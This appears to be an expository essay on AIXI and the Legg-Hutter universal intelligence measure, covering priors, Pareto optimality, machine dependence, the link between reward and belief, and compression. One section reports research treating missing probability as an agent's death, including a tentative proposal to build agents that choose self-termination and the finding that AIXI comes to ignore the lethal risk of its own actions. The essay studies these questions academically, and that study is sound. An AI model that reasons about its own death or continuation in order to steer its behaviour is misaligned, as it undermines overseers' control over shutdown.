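In 2003 Hutter defined an ordering of policies by intelligence, in which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if it has at least as much expected future reward under ξ after every possible history. (If a policy would never have produced some history, Hutter changes its past actions to fit and leaves its future actions unchanged.) AIXI is at the top because it maximises this expectation after every history. Many other pairs of policies can't be ranked. If one policy plays chess well and picks fruit badly, and another does the reverse, neither is ahead after every history. Hutter wondered how useful the ordering would be for agents of intermediate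 intelligence. He also wrote that a proof that the ordering reliably measures intelligence would prove AIXI universally optimal. He believed the ordering was reliable but had no proof.

Legg and Hutter later replaced the ordering with a single number. They define intelligence in words as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν · V(π, ν), with w_ν = 2^(−K(ν))

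The formula multiplies the policy's value in each computable environment ν by that environment's weight and adds up the results. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they need no discount factor. Leike and Hutter use a discount instead and allow a slightly larger class of environments. They also note that Υ(π) equals V(π, ξ) before the first action, since ξ averages the environments with the same weights. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score.

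If q₁ and q₂ were the only environments, taking A would score 0.05 and taking B would score 0.1, the same sums that AIXI compared when it chose B.

Legg and Hutter also consider how some simpler agents would rank. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it excels in one environment with a small weight and is useless in nearly all the others. A crude learner would score higher by keeping a table of the rewards that followed each action and observation, then taking the action that looks best nine times out of ten. Almost every environment has some regularity that such a learner can exploit.

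Looking ahead raises the score further, as Legg and Hutter show with a playground slide. In cycle k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none and sliding down gives 2^(−k). Climbing and then sliding yields over five times as much reward as resting twice, but an agent that considers only its next reward will rest.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is incomputable. Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition of intelligence and accept that a practical test could sample only finitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building such a test is not straightforward.

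### Simplicity in the beliefs and in the score

The simplicity prior supplies AIXI's beliefs about which environment it is in, and it also supplies the weight each environment carries in Υ. These roles are separate, since an agent that acts at random has no beliefs but still has a score. AIXI chooses its actions using the same weights that Υ uses to score them. The score measures the agent's expected reward across environments, not whether the agent prefers simplicity.

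A thought experiment from Leike and Hutter shows that Υ does not measure a preference for short programs. They give AIXI a "twin sister" that has the same prior and makes the same predictions but chooses the actions with the lowest expected reward. Its Υ is the lowest of any policy, though still above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. If Υ measured that preference, the two agents would score the same.

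A policy's simplicity does not raise its Υ score either. A very short program can do nothing at every step, but it earns little in environments where reward requires action. AIXI has the highest score, although no program of any length computes it. Simple outcomes do not raise the score either. In the worked decision, B produced the irregular string, and only its reward counted.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that responds to the agent's actions in complicated ways but always gives the maximum reward. Its program is long, so its weight is small, yet every policy is perfect in it. The combination lock is simple but difficult, because its setting is easy to describe but can take a million attempts to find.

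Legg and Hutter had two reasons for weighting environments this way. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. They also wanted agents to score higher, on average, for using Occam's razor correctly. If a question on an intelligence test is to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Someone who answers 58 loses marks, and an agent that reasons the same way loses reward in the simple environments, which have most of the weight.

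The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They point out that statistical learning theory justifies preferring simple hypotheses without assuming that the truth is simple.

Part of Legg and Hutter's argument survives this objection. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number of bits, so if the weights have a finite total, they must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. But this does not determine how fast they shrink, and a particular complicated environment can still have an enormous weight.

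### The score as a scale for AI progress

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the score to describe how far machine intelligence could go. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, artificial superintelligence (ASI) much higher, and AIXI at the top of the scale. To count as ASI, a system would have to outperform, for example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

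They do not calculate a score for any system, and they say they are not using the measure literally. They take from it only the idea of a continuum with a known upper limit.

AIXI scores highest only on average, so a specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI must eventually win as the set of tasks grows broader, provided it has the same training data. This holds if the average score over the broader set approaches the Legg-Hutter average, with the weights AIXI uses. Adding more tasks would not be enough, because the added tasks could be ones that AIXI does badly on.

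They also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI systems that have to be useful in our world. One answer is to count only tasks of human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A less strict answer is to measure complexity on a different universal Turing machine, which would change each environment's weight. The score therefore depends on the choice of machine, so claiming the highest score means little without specifying the machine.

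### Pareto optimality

One of Hutter's optimality claims, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, doesn't depend on the exact weights. Pareto optimal means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a larger weighted sum than AIXI, because every environment has a positive weight, but AIXI already has the largest sum. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

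Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. For example, take an orchard robot that lives for ten steps and never moves, and a second robot that stands still for three steps and then starts picking fruit. The second robot does not do at least as well as the first in every environment. Suppose an environment treats both robots alike for three steps, then gives a reward of 1 at each of the seven remaining steps if the robot's fourth action is to stand still, and 0 otherwise. The idle robot gets 7 more than the fruit picker in this environment.

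If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the same construction gives another environment where the policy does better than the rival. The two policies must act differently after some shared history. Leike and Hutter build a "buddy environment" that replays this history, then gives reward for ever if the agent takes the policy's next action and punishes it for any other. The environment's program contains only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. Its structure is also simple enough that the result holds for much smaller classes of environments.

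Buddy environments are contrived, and one that has to replay a long and irregular history would have a tiny weight. But Pareto optimality does not depend on weights, so a single buddy environment is enough to make a robot that never moves Pareto optimal too. The theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is true, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to that robot.

### Choosing when no policy dominates

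The result matters for decision theory. Dominitz and Manski describe decision theory as having two steps, the first of which is to eliminate any action that is dominated, meaning that some other action is never worse and sometimes better. Almost everyone accepts this step. For AIXI, this step eliminates no policies, because no policy dominates another when every computable environment is possible. Dominitz and Manski warn that an unrealistically large set of possibilities makes dominated actions look undominated, and AIXI's set is about as large as possible.

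The second step is to choose among the remaining actions, and here they say there is no single best method. The Bayesian method maximises an average weighted by subjective probabilities. Υ has this form. The maximin method chooses the action with the best worst case. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best action in the same environment, is smallest. In the worked decision, the figures are:

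| Action | Reward in q₁ | Reward in q₂ | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Maximin and minimax regret both select B, however long the programs are. AIXI also selects B when q₂ has 4 bits, but switches to A when q₂ has 7. Someone who uses minimax regret could agree with AIXI about every reward and probability and still consider the switch to A a mistake. Decision theory does not settle whether that person or AIXI is more intelligent, as Dominitz and Manski stress, although they find minimax regret appealing.

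A good reason to use the Bayesian method for AIXI's class of environments is that the other two methods rate all deterministic policies equally. One computable environment gives reward 0 for ever whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same worst case. For any deterministic policy, there is also an environment in which the policy's first action leads to reward 0 for ever and every other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest regret of every deterministic policy is therefore 1. Weighting the environments breaks these ties, but the choice of policy then depends on the weights.

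Hutter's stronger condition, balanced Pareto optimality, does use the weights. Hutter observes that large gains in many environments might be worth a small loss in a few others. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal if switching to another policy never gives a net gain under ξ. When q₁ and q₂ are the only environments, both A and B are Pareto optimal, since A is better in q₁ and B is better in q₂. But with q₂ at 4 bits, switching from A to B gives a net gain of 0.267 under ξ, so only B is balanced Pareto optimal.

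This condition excludes the idle robot on an ordinary machine. But Leike and Hutter point out that a policy satisfies it exactly when it has the highest Legg-Hutter score. AIXI has that score by definition, so the theorem adds no independent evidence that AIXI is a good agent.

### When the examiner uses another machine

Legg and Hutter expected the choice of universal machine to matter little. They described K as nearly independent of it and said the difference would be small for reasonable machines. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argues that their intelligence measure is unbiased only if the allowed machines are restricted. Leike and Hutter show how large the bias can be without such a restriction.

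They define an environment ν in which the first action decides everything. Action α leads to heaven and action β to hell. They then mix it with an ordinary universal mixture ξ:

ξ′ = 0.999 ν + 0.001 ξ

Like the dogmatic prior, the new mixture is still universal. Suppose one policy starts with α and then plays badly, so that it is worth only 0.3 under ξ. Another starts with β but is otherwise superb and is worth 0.8 under ξ. Their scores on the new scale are:

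| Policy | Contribution of ν | Contribution of ξ | Score under ξ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, then poor play | 0.999 × 1 | 0.001 × 0.3 | 0.9993 |
| β, then superb play | 0.999 × 0 | 0.001 × 0.8 | 0.0008 |

The first action accounts for 0.999 of the score, and performance in all other environments adds at most 0.001, so no deterministic policy can score between 0.001 and 0.999.

An examiner can use this to give AIXI a low score. The examiner finds out which action the AIXI built on ξ takes first, then writes ν so that this action leads to hell. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Only the examiner's machine has changed, so AIXI behaves as before.

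It also works the other way round, with the examiner's weights fixed and a different machine for AIXI. Leike and Hutter first find a computable policy with nearly the lowest possible score, then give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow this policy for fear of hell. To see that such a policy exists, imagine copying the twin sister's actions into a table for the first few steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 66 accounts for less than 0.1% of the total value, so 66 steps are enough to come within 0.001 of her score. (The table would need about 7 × 10^19 entries even with only two possible percepts, and nobody could work them out. The proof requires only that it exists.)

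Dogmatic weights can also raise a score. Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the highest available score under a suitable choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing, which such a choice makes almost maximally intelligent by this measure.

Solomonoff's predictor suffers less from this problem, because evidence gradually corrects a bad choice of machine. The Legg-Hutter score uses the weights from before any observation, so evidence never corrects them. The objection that the machines in these proofs are unnatural meets the same difficulty here as it did with the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, but they still think it may serve as a gold standard for AI.

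### Optimal by construction

Hutter had already suggested in 2003 that one could regard AIXI as optimal by construction, as statisticians do with some simpler problems. This defence does not require a neutral machine.

One of these is the bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines, each with its own fixed but unknown probability of paying out. The traditional Bayesian approach is to assume that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each machine and maximise the expected total winnings. John Gittins found an exact solution, in which the gambler calculates an index for each machine from its record so far and plays the machine with the highest index. Hutter notes that many people regard this solution as optimal, although there are justified alternatives. The gambler may well win less than someone who knew the probabilities, but this isn't considered a flaw in the solution.

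Hutter's other example is Laplace's rule for predicting repeated events, which also starts by treating every probability as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds. If a tree has dropped fruit on three days out of three, the probability that it drops fruit on the fourth is 4/5. Hutter calls the rule reasonable but more controversial.

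AIXI has an unknown environment μ instead of the unknown probability, and the weights 2^(−K(ν)) instead of the uniform prior. Comparing AIXI with AIμ, which knows μ, then shows how much harder it is to act without that knowledge, rather than whether AIXI is optimal.

The analogy is fair in one respect, because the uniform prior is also a choice. Someone could instead treat every probability of getting fruit on two days running as equally likely, and would then give the fourth day 5/6. But the difference is small and soon shrinks. After 98 straight days of fruit, the two predictions are 99/100 and 100/101. A gambler who picks a bad slot machine also loses only one play and can still try the others. In AIXI's class of environments, the first action can end all future reward, and two universal priors can differ almost completely on which action that is.

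The defence therefore establishes that AIXI is optimal relative to stated beliefs and a stated horizon, so someone who accepts both has no better policy available. Two AIXIs built on different universal Turing machines can each score highest under their own weights and near the bottom under the other's. Leike and Hutter's results are consistent with this relative optimality, but it is much weaker than the universal optimality Hutter originally claimed.

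AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward under its prior. Agents with other priors can be optimal in the same sense. For example, an agent that considers just three environments, weights them equally and maximises expected reward under that mixture is also optimal by construction. The simplicity prior determines which expectation AIXI maximises, and that choice needs a separate justification.

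The goal can also vary. The orchard robot that maximises blue pixels instead of reward can be optimal for its own goal while using AIXI's prior. Its Legg-Hutter score would probably be low, because Υ measures only reward.

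## Whether prior and reward can be told apart

Someone who saw only what AIXI did could explain its behaviour with a different prior and a different goal, because its choices depend only on products of weight and value, and many pairs of factors give the same product. The orchard robot that maximised blue pixels had the same prior as AIXI but a different goal, which suggests that the prior and the goal are still separate parts of the agent.

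### The rescaling argument

Let w_ν be the weight of environment ν. AIXI chooses the policy π with the highest weighted sum of values. For any positive numbers c_ν, one for each environment,

Σ_ν w_ν · V(π, ν)

= Σ_ν (w_ν / c_ν) · (c_ν · V(π, ν))

The second line describes an agent that divides the weight of ν by c_ν and multiplies every reward in ν by c_ν. Each policy has the same score on both lines, so the same policy scores highest on both.

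In the worked decision, q₂ had 4 bits and action B earned a reward of 1 in it. Suppose another agent gives q₂ the weight of a 5-bit program but counts its rewards double. Its scores are:

- A: 1/8 × 0.4 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.05
- B: 1/8 × 0.3 + 1/32 × 2 = 0.1

AIXI had the same scores, so both agents take B. But AIXI considers q₁ twice as likely as q₂, and the other agent considers q₁ four times as likely. Further evidence won't make their choices differ, because Bayes' rule multiplies both agents' weights for q₂ by the same probability, so the factors of ½ and 2 still cancel after every percept.

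Rescaling can even remove the preference for short programs from the agent's beliefs. If q₂ has the same weight as q₁ and its rewards count for half, the scores are again 0.05 and 0.1. This agent considers the two programs equally likely and values reward more in the shorter one. (An infinite list of environments can't have equal weights, but any other positive weights with a finite total will do.)

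Economists and statisticians call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where the value of a prize depends on which state of the world is true. Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities from her choices if those choices satisfy certain axioms. But his axioms exclude only some forms of state-dependent utility, so the choices alone do not determine the probabilities. In 1974 the economist Kenneth Arrow claimed that observation cannot uniquely separate tastes from beliefs when preferences depend on the state.

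Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld, who contributed to this literature, give an example with two currencies, C₁ and C₂. One unit of C₂ is worth half a unit of C₁ in state 1 and two units of C₁ in state 2. A person has to choose between decisions a and b, which lead to these losses:

| Decision | State 1, in C₁ | State 2, in C₁ | State 1, in C₂ | State 2, in C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
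| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Someone who minimises her worst loss chooses b if she counts in C₁ and a if she counts in C₂. Someone who minimises her expected loss can change currency without changing her choice, provided she also adjusts her probabilities. In C₁, with the states equally likely, her expected loss is 1.25 from a and 1 from b. In C₂, with probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5, it is 1 from a and 0.8 from b. She chooses b either way, so nobody can tell from her choice which probabilities she holds.

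The rescaling argument applies to agents that maximise expected value, as AIXI does, but not to agents that use worst-case rules, because those rules have no weights to offset a change in the values.

### Priors as degrees of caring

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that the weights a prior gives to possible worlds may be values. His essay *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four readings of these weights. The usual reading is that only one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. If all possible worlds are real, the weights could instead be beliefs about which world one is in, measures of how real each world is, or measures of how much one cares about each world.

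Dai leans towards the view that a prior expresses what someone cares about rather than what they believe, because every prior seems arbitrary. A prior comes before any observation, so it should represent total ignorance, but Solomonoff's prior contains information about which universal Turing machine its author used. Dai asks where that information came from. Arbitrary beliefs are hard to defend, but people may be allowed arbitrary values. He concedes that this view adds another hard problem to the many that already exist about values.

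Some philosophers treat the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in a similar way. On this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch, and these philosophers understand a result's probability as how much a rational agent cares about the branch where it occurs.

On Dai's reading, a reward in a program with ten extra bits matters 1/1,024 as much to AIXI as the same reward in the shorter program. The two robots that disagreed about tomorrow's fruit because they used different universal machines would simply care about different worlds. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, an essay that shares this view, says that believing a coin has a 90% probability of landing heads means caring nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. The essay acknowledges that this seems to imply that nobody's beliefs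 can be wrong, but argues that it need not. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, which builds on Dai's work, argues that the possible definitions of probability don't really work and looks for a concept to replace probability.

One reader of Dai's essay asked why he should care about simple worlds when he could care about worlds where everything goes as he wishes. In reply, he was asked whether he would spend all his money on lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, perhaps he already cared more about simple worlds. The reader answered that his past wishes had failed, which he took as evidence about the world he was in. A preference for simple worlds and a belief about which world he is in would each explain why he doesn't buy the tickets, so the test can't distinguish between them.

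Even if the prior measures how much AIXI cares about each environment, AIXI does not try to make anything simpler. Each weight belongs to a whole environment, and no action can change which environment the agent is in. In the worked decision, the simplicity seeker takes A, while AIXI takes B under every rescaling.

### Rewards are part of the evidence

One reply to the rescaling argument is that AIXI observes its rewards as numbers, usually between 0 and 1. Doubling the rewards in q₂ would make B return 2, which is outside that range. It would also change what AIXI infers from its history. Suppose both programs returned a reward of 0.5 yesterday, and AIXI observed 0.5. With its rewards doubled, q₂ would have returned 1, so AIXI would already have ruled it out. The altered q₂ is also a different program, and its weight depends on its own length.

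The fixed range doesn't fully separate reward from probability. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows this by reducing every reward to either 0 or 1. The basic idea is to replace a reward r between 0 and 1 with a reward that is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. In q₁, for example, action A's reward of 0.4 becomes a 40% chance of 1. The expected reward is still 0.4, but the environment's probabilities now encode the size of the original reward. Catt proves that an environment with only these two rewards can preserve a policy's value exactly if neither the policy nor the environment's percepts depend on past rewards.

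The conversion fails for environments in general because rewards also carry information. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, ½ or 1 and determines the average reward at every later step:

| First reward | Average reward at each later step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ⅔ |
| 1 | ⅓ |

A single bit can't distinguish three possible first rewards, so at least two of them lead to the same history, which can't have both of the original values. The numbers on the reward channel are therefore evidence as well as part of the goal, and changing them can change what the agent knows.

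But the factor can move into the goal while the numbers stay the same. Mennen's utility function takes the environment program as an input, so it can count the same reward twice as much in q₂. The utility functions of Wyeth and Hutter depend only on the history, so they must assign a history the same utility whichever program produced it. But after action B, a reward of 1 can come only from q₂, so a utility function over histories could still count that reward as 2.

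Hutter's definition excludes this by making a reward of 1 worth the same in every environment. With that rule and a fixed universal machine, AIXI has one prior and one goal. The rule is a reasonable convention, since the designer decides what the reward channel means, but the agent's choices cannot confirm it.

### Predictions that need no reward

The weights also determine forecasts, and these can be right or wrong whatever anyone cares about. AIXI gives a probability of 1/3 to receiving a reward of 1 after action B. The agent that halves q₂'s weight and doubles its rewards gives it 1/5. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses log₂(1/p) bits:

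| Reward after B | Loss with AIXI's prior | Loss with the rescaled prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |

The agents take the same actions but make different forecasts. Solomonoff's limit on a predictor's mistakes does not involve reward either, so the prior has a use independent of the goal. This is the better of the two replies, because it shows that rescaling changes the forecasts even when the percepts and actions stay the same.

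However, it requires access to the agent's forecasts. Suppose we ask both agents for a forecast and reward them for accuracy. The rescaled agent counts its reward double if q₂ is true, which exactly offsets the lower weight it gives q₂. Its best report is therefore 1/3, the same as AIXI's. A commenter on Dai's essay suggested treating accurate belief as a kind of practical success, measured by a scoring rule. If we could judge an agent only by its choices, this would again leave us unable to tell its prior from its reward, but we can read ξ from AIXI's definition.

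A score also tests only the forecasts for percepts the agent receives. The orchard robot with the dogmatic prior never leaves its poor tree, because it gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment that punishes leaving. Another robot could give this environment and the ordinary mixture equal weight but care 999 times as much about the punishing one. It would also stay, and it would make the same forecasts for the percepts it receives, because the mixture and the punishing environment agree until the robot leaves. The two robots' forecasts differ only about what would happen after leaving, and neither robot leaves to test them.

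### Missing probability as death

The definition of AIXI itself mixes belief and goal in one place. The probabilities in ξ can add up to less than one because some programs stop returning percepts. The standard value function multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it, so the missing probability adds nothing to the sum, just as a reward of zero would.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy needs the latest percept in order to choose the next action, so the interaction ends if no percept arrives. After history h and action a, the chance of death in environment ν is

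L = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" compares two environments. In the first, the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than 1, with a shortfall of L. In the second, the agent enters a permanent death state with probability L and receives a reward of 0 at every later step. The paper proves that every policy has the same value in both. The agent therefore acts as if the first environment gave a reward of 0 after death, although that environment doesn't specify one.

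Death is therefore the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ avoids certain immediate death if no reward is negative and some other action is worth more than zero. If every reward is negative, AIμ chooses certain death whenever it can. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this to make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough, but warn that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

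The chance of death is a belief, and evidence can move it away from the truth. Suppose an environment has a 10% chance of ending at each step, and a safe version of it returns the same percepts but never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the dangerous version by 0.9. After 50 steps, the odds have fallen to about 0.5% of their starting value, even if the dangerous version is true. This happens because only AIXI's death would count against the safe version, and AIXI can never observe its own death.

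Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, however dangerous, AIXI's estimate of the chance that the actions it takes will kill it tends to zero. Its estimate for other actions can remain high. For example, if AIXI never steps off a cliff, it gets no evidence about whether the fall would kill it.

### A shift that reverses the choice

When probability is missing, adding the same number to every reward can reverse a choice. A calculation with Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows this. The environment has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Each time the agent takes action 2, the environment has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t).

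A safe policy that always takes action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. A risky policy that always takes action 2 survives to receive its reward at step t with probability 2^(−t), so it is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔. The agent should therefore play safe.

Now subtract 3 from every reward. Action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1:

| Policy | Original value | Value after the shift | Original value without termination | Shifted value without termination |
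|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Risky | ⅔ | −⅓ | 2 | −1 |

After the shift, the risky policy is better. If the environment never ended, the risky policy would be better by 1 both before and after the shift. The shift takes 3 from the safe policy, which receives every reward, but only 1 from the risky policy, which usually ends early. The designer's choice of zero therefore determines how bad ending is, even though the environment's probabilities and the differences between its rewards stay the same.

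An explicit death state would prevent the reversal. If the reward for death is 0 before the shift and −3 after it, the risky policy is then worth −⅓ − 2 = −7/3, and the safe policy is still better by ⅓. The reversal happens because the standard definition leaves the value of death at zero while every other reward shifts.

The definition of value also has to specify how to treat rewards from histories that end early. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two definitions that differ only in this respect. The calculation above keeps those rewards. AIXI's one-line formula counts only futures that last until the final step, so it drops all the rewards from a history that ends early. Under that rule, the risky policy's original value approaches 0 as the lifetime grows.

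### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop making predictions while the world it was meant to describe goes on.

One proposal is to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. Each distribution in the set gives every event at least the probability that the semimeasure gives it, and each assigns the missing probability to possible continuations differently.

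To evaluate a policy, they use the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for probabilities that need not add up. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

The Choquet integral adds up, over all levels b, the probability that utility is at least b. When the probabilities sum to one, this gives the usual expected value. When some probability is missing, a history that breaks off counts towards a level only if every possible continuation would reach that level. The result equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it prepares for the worst case.

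In the perilous environment, the worst continuation depends on which rewards are possible. If they are 1 and 2, a history that breaks off counts as if it continued with a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy is then worth ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, which is more than the safe policy's 1. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation pays nothing and the risky policy is worth ⅔ again. The table compares these results with the other treatments, including normalisation, which ignores programs that have stopped and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The safe policy is worth 1 before the shift and −2 after it in every row:

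| Treatment of the missing probability | Risky policy before the shift | Risky policy after the shift | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward, as in the standard definition | ⅔ | −⅓ | Safe, then risky |
| Death state whose reward shifts with the others | ⅔ | −7/3 | Safe both times |
| Choquet integral, rewards 1 and 2 possible | 4/3 | −5/3 | Risky both times |
| Choquet integral, 0 also possible | ⅔ | −7/3 | Safe both times |
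| Normalisation | 2 | −1 | Risky both times |

The Choquet integral prevents the reversal because the worst possible reward shifts with the rest. But the agent's choice now depends on whether 0 counts as a possible reward, even though this environment never returns it.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the standard value when no reward is negative and a reward of zero is possible. The usual AIXI formula is therefore compatible with two readings of missing probability. An agent can treat it as death with a reward of zero, or admit ignorance and assume the worst, and it will make the same choices either way.

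The two readings also differ in what a computer can approximate. Under suitable conditions on the utility function and the probabilities, a program can approach the Choquet value from below. A program generally cannot do this for the standard value under the death reading if some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this advantage does not improve on the known result that nearly optimal versions of AIXI are limit computable.

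They also accept that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation. Such a normalisation would settle the question within the agent's beliefs. Under the death reading, someone has to decide how bad death is, and that decision is part of the goal.

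## Claims that mistake the prior for the goal

AIXI's goal is reward, but some descriptions of AIXI put simplicity, or something else connected with the prior, where the reward should be.

### Expecting a simple world and wanting one

AIXI starts out expecting a simple environment, but this doesn't mean that it prefers one or that it acts to keep its percepts predictable. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) come close to the second idea in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, where they claim that AIXI's decision criterion is mathematically equivalent to minimising expected variational free energy. This quantity comes from active inference, a theory of mind and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and it includes a term for prediction error, or surprise. They conclude that AIXI is curious, because learning about the environment reduces uncertainty, but a reader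 could as easily conclude that AIXI avoids surprises.

Their argument begins by turning AIXI's values into probabilities. If Q(a) is the reward AIXI expects from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, they define

p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(a′))

In the worked decision, A had an expected reward of 0.267 and B had one of 0.533, which gives B a probability of 57%. The action with the highest expected reward is always the most probable, so an agent that takes the most probable action behaves like AIXI. But this probability describes the action, not the percepts that follow it. An action with very unpredictable results has a high p(a) if its expected reward is high. The surprise in the free-energy formula is a separate term and does not affect AIXI's choice of action.

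Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents show what AIXI would do if surprise or information were its goal. They use a Bayesian mixture as AIXI does, but *AIXIjs* classes them as utility agents, which means that a utility function replaces the reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) discusses two kinds. The entropy-seeking agent values a percept e, received after history h and action a, by how improbable it was:

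u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e | h, a)

A percept with probability ½ is worth 1 bit, and one with probability 1/256 is worth 8. (A variant uses −ξ(e | h, a), which puts single percepts in the same order.) The information-seeking agent values a percept by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in:

u(e) = Ent(w | h) − Ent(w | h, a, e)

Here w stands for the environments' current weights, and Ent is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The expected value of this utility under the mixture ξ is Σ_ν w_ν · KL(ν ‖ ξ), where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far ν's predictions are from ξ's.

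Suppose the orchard robot has one step left and considers two environments equally likely. They differ only in what is written on a sign. The robot can read the sign, face a blank wall, watch eight random black or white pixels on a broken screen, or shake a tree that drops fruit half the time:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected surprise | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face the wall | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
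| Watch the screen | 0 | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| Read the sign | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Shake the tree | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The four agents would make the same predictions but act differently. AIXI shakes the tree, and the information-seeking agent reads the sign. The entropy-seeking agent watches the screen, which illustrates its known weakness in environments that involve chance, where noise distracts it from telling environments apart. Only an agent whose goal was predictable percepts would face the wall.

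*AIXIjs* says knowledge-seeking agents have the advantage of needing no arbitrary reward signal, since knowledge is an objective quantity once the prior and the class of environments are chosen. But the prior is then part of these agents' goal, because both utility functions contain the agent's own probabilities. A different universal machine would change what they value as well as what they believe, whereas AIXI's reward sum does not contain the agent's probabilities.

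The difference in goals also affects how much the agents explore. Leike and Hutter (2017) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that knowledge-seeking agents eventually learn their environment fully, while AIXI explores too little to remove the prior's bias. Expecting a simple world therefore affects where AIXI looks for reward, but a complicated world with more reward would serve its goal better.

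### Compression as a method and as a goal

In 2006 Hutter launched a prize for compressing text from the English Wikipedia. It pays €5,000 for each one percent improvement on the record. The size of the decompression program counts along with that of the compressed file, so entrants gain nothing by moving knowledge from the file into the program. In July 2026 Vladimir Ivanov set a record of 100,424,672 bytes, about a tenth of the original text's size.

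The organisers regard compressing text and building AI as equivalent problems, partly because a good predictor makes a good compressor. A coding program can store a symbol to which the predictor gave probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. A bit predicted with probability ½ takes up one bit, while one predicted with probability 0.97 takes up about 0.04. The compressed file's size is therefore almost equal to the predictor's total loss under the logarithmic score. They also rely on Hutter's theory, in which an agent with a goal should act on the assumption that one of the shorter programs consistent with its history probably controls the environment.

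Compression is a way to get good beliefs, but it doesn't determine what an agent does with them. An agent with the same prior as AIXI that chose the actions with the lowest expected reward would compress Wikipedia exactly as well as AIXI. The prize's organisers could answer that prediction is the hard part, because once an agent has ξ and a reward, choosing the action is a mechanical search. That is a reasonable case for the prize, but it doesn't show that compression and intelligence are equivalent. A text compressor also has no reason to explore, because its predictions don't change the file.

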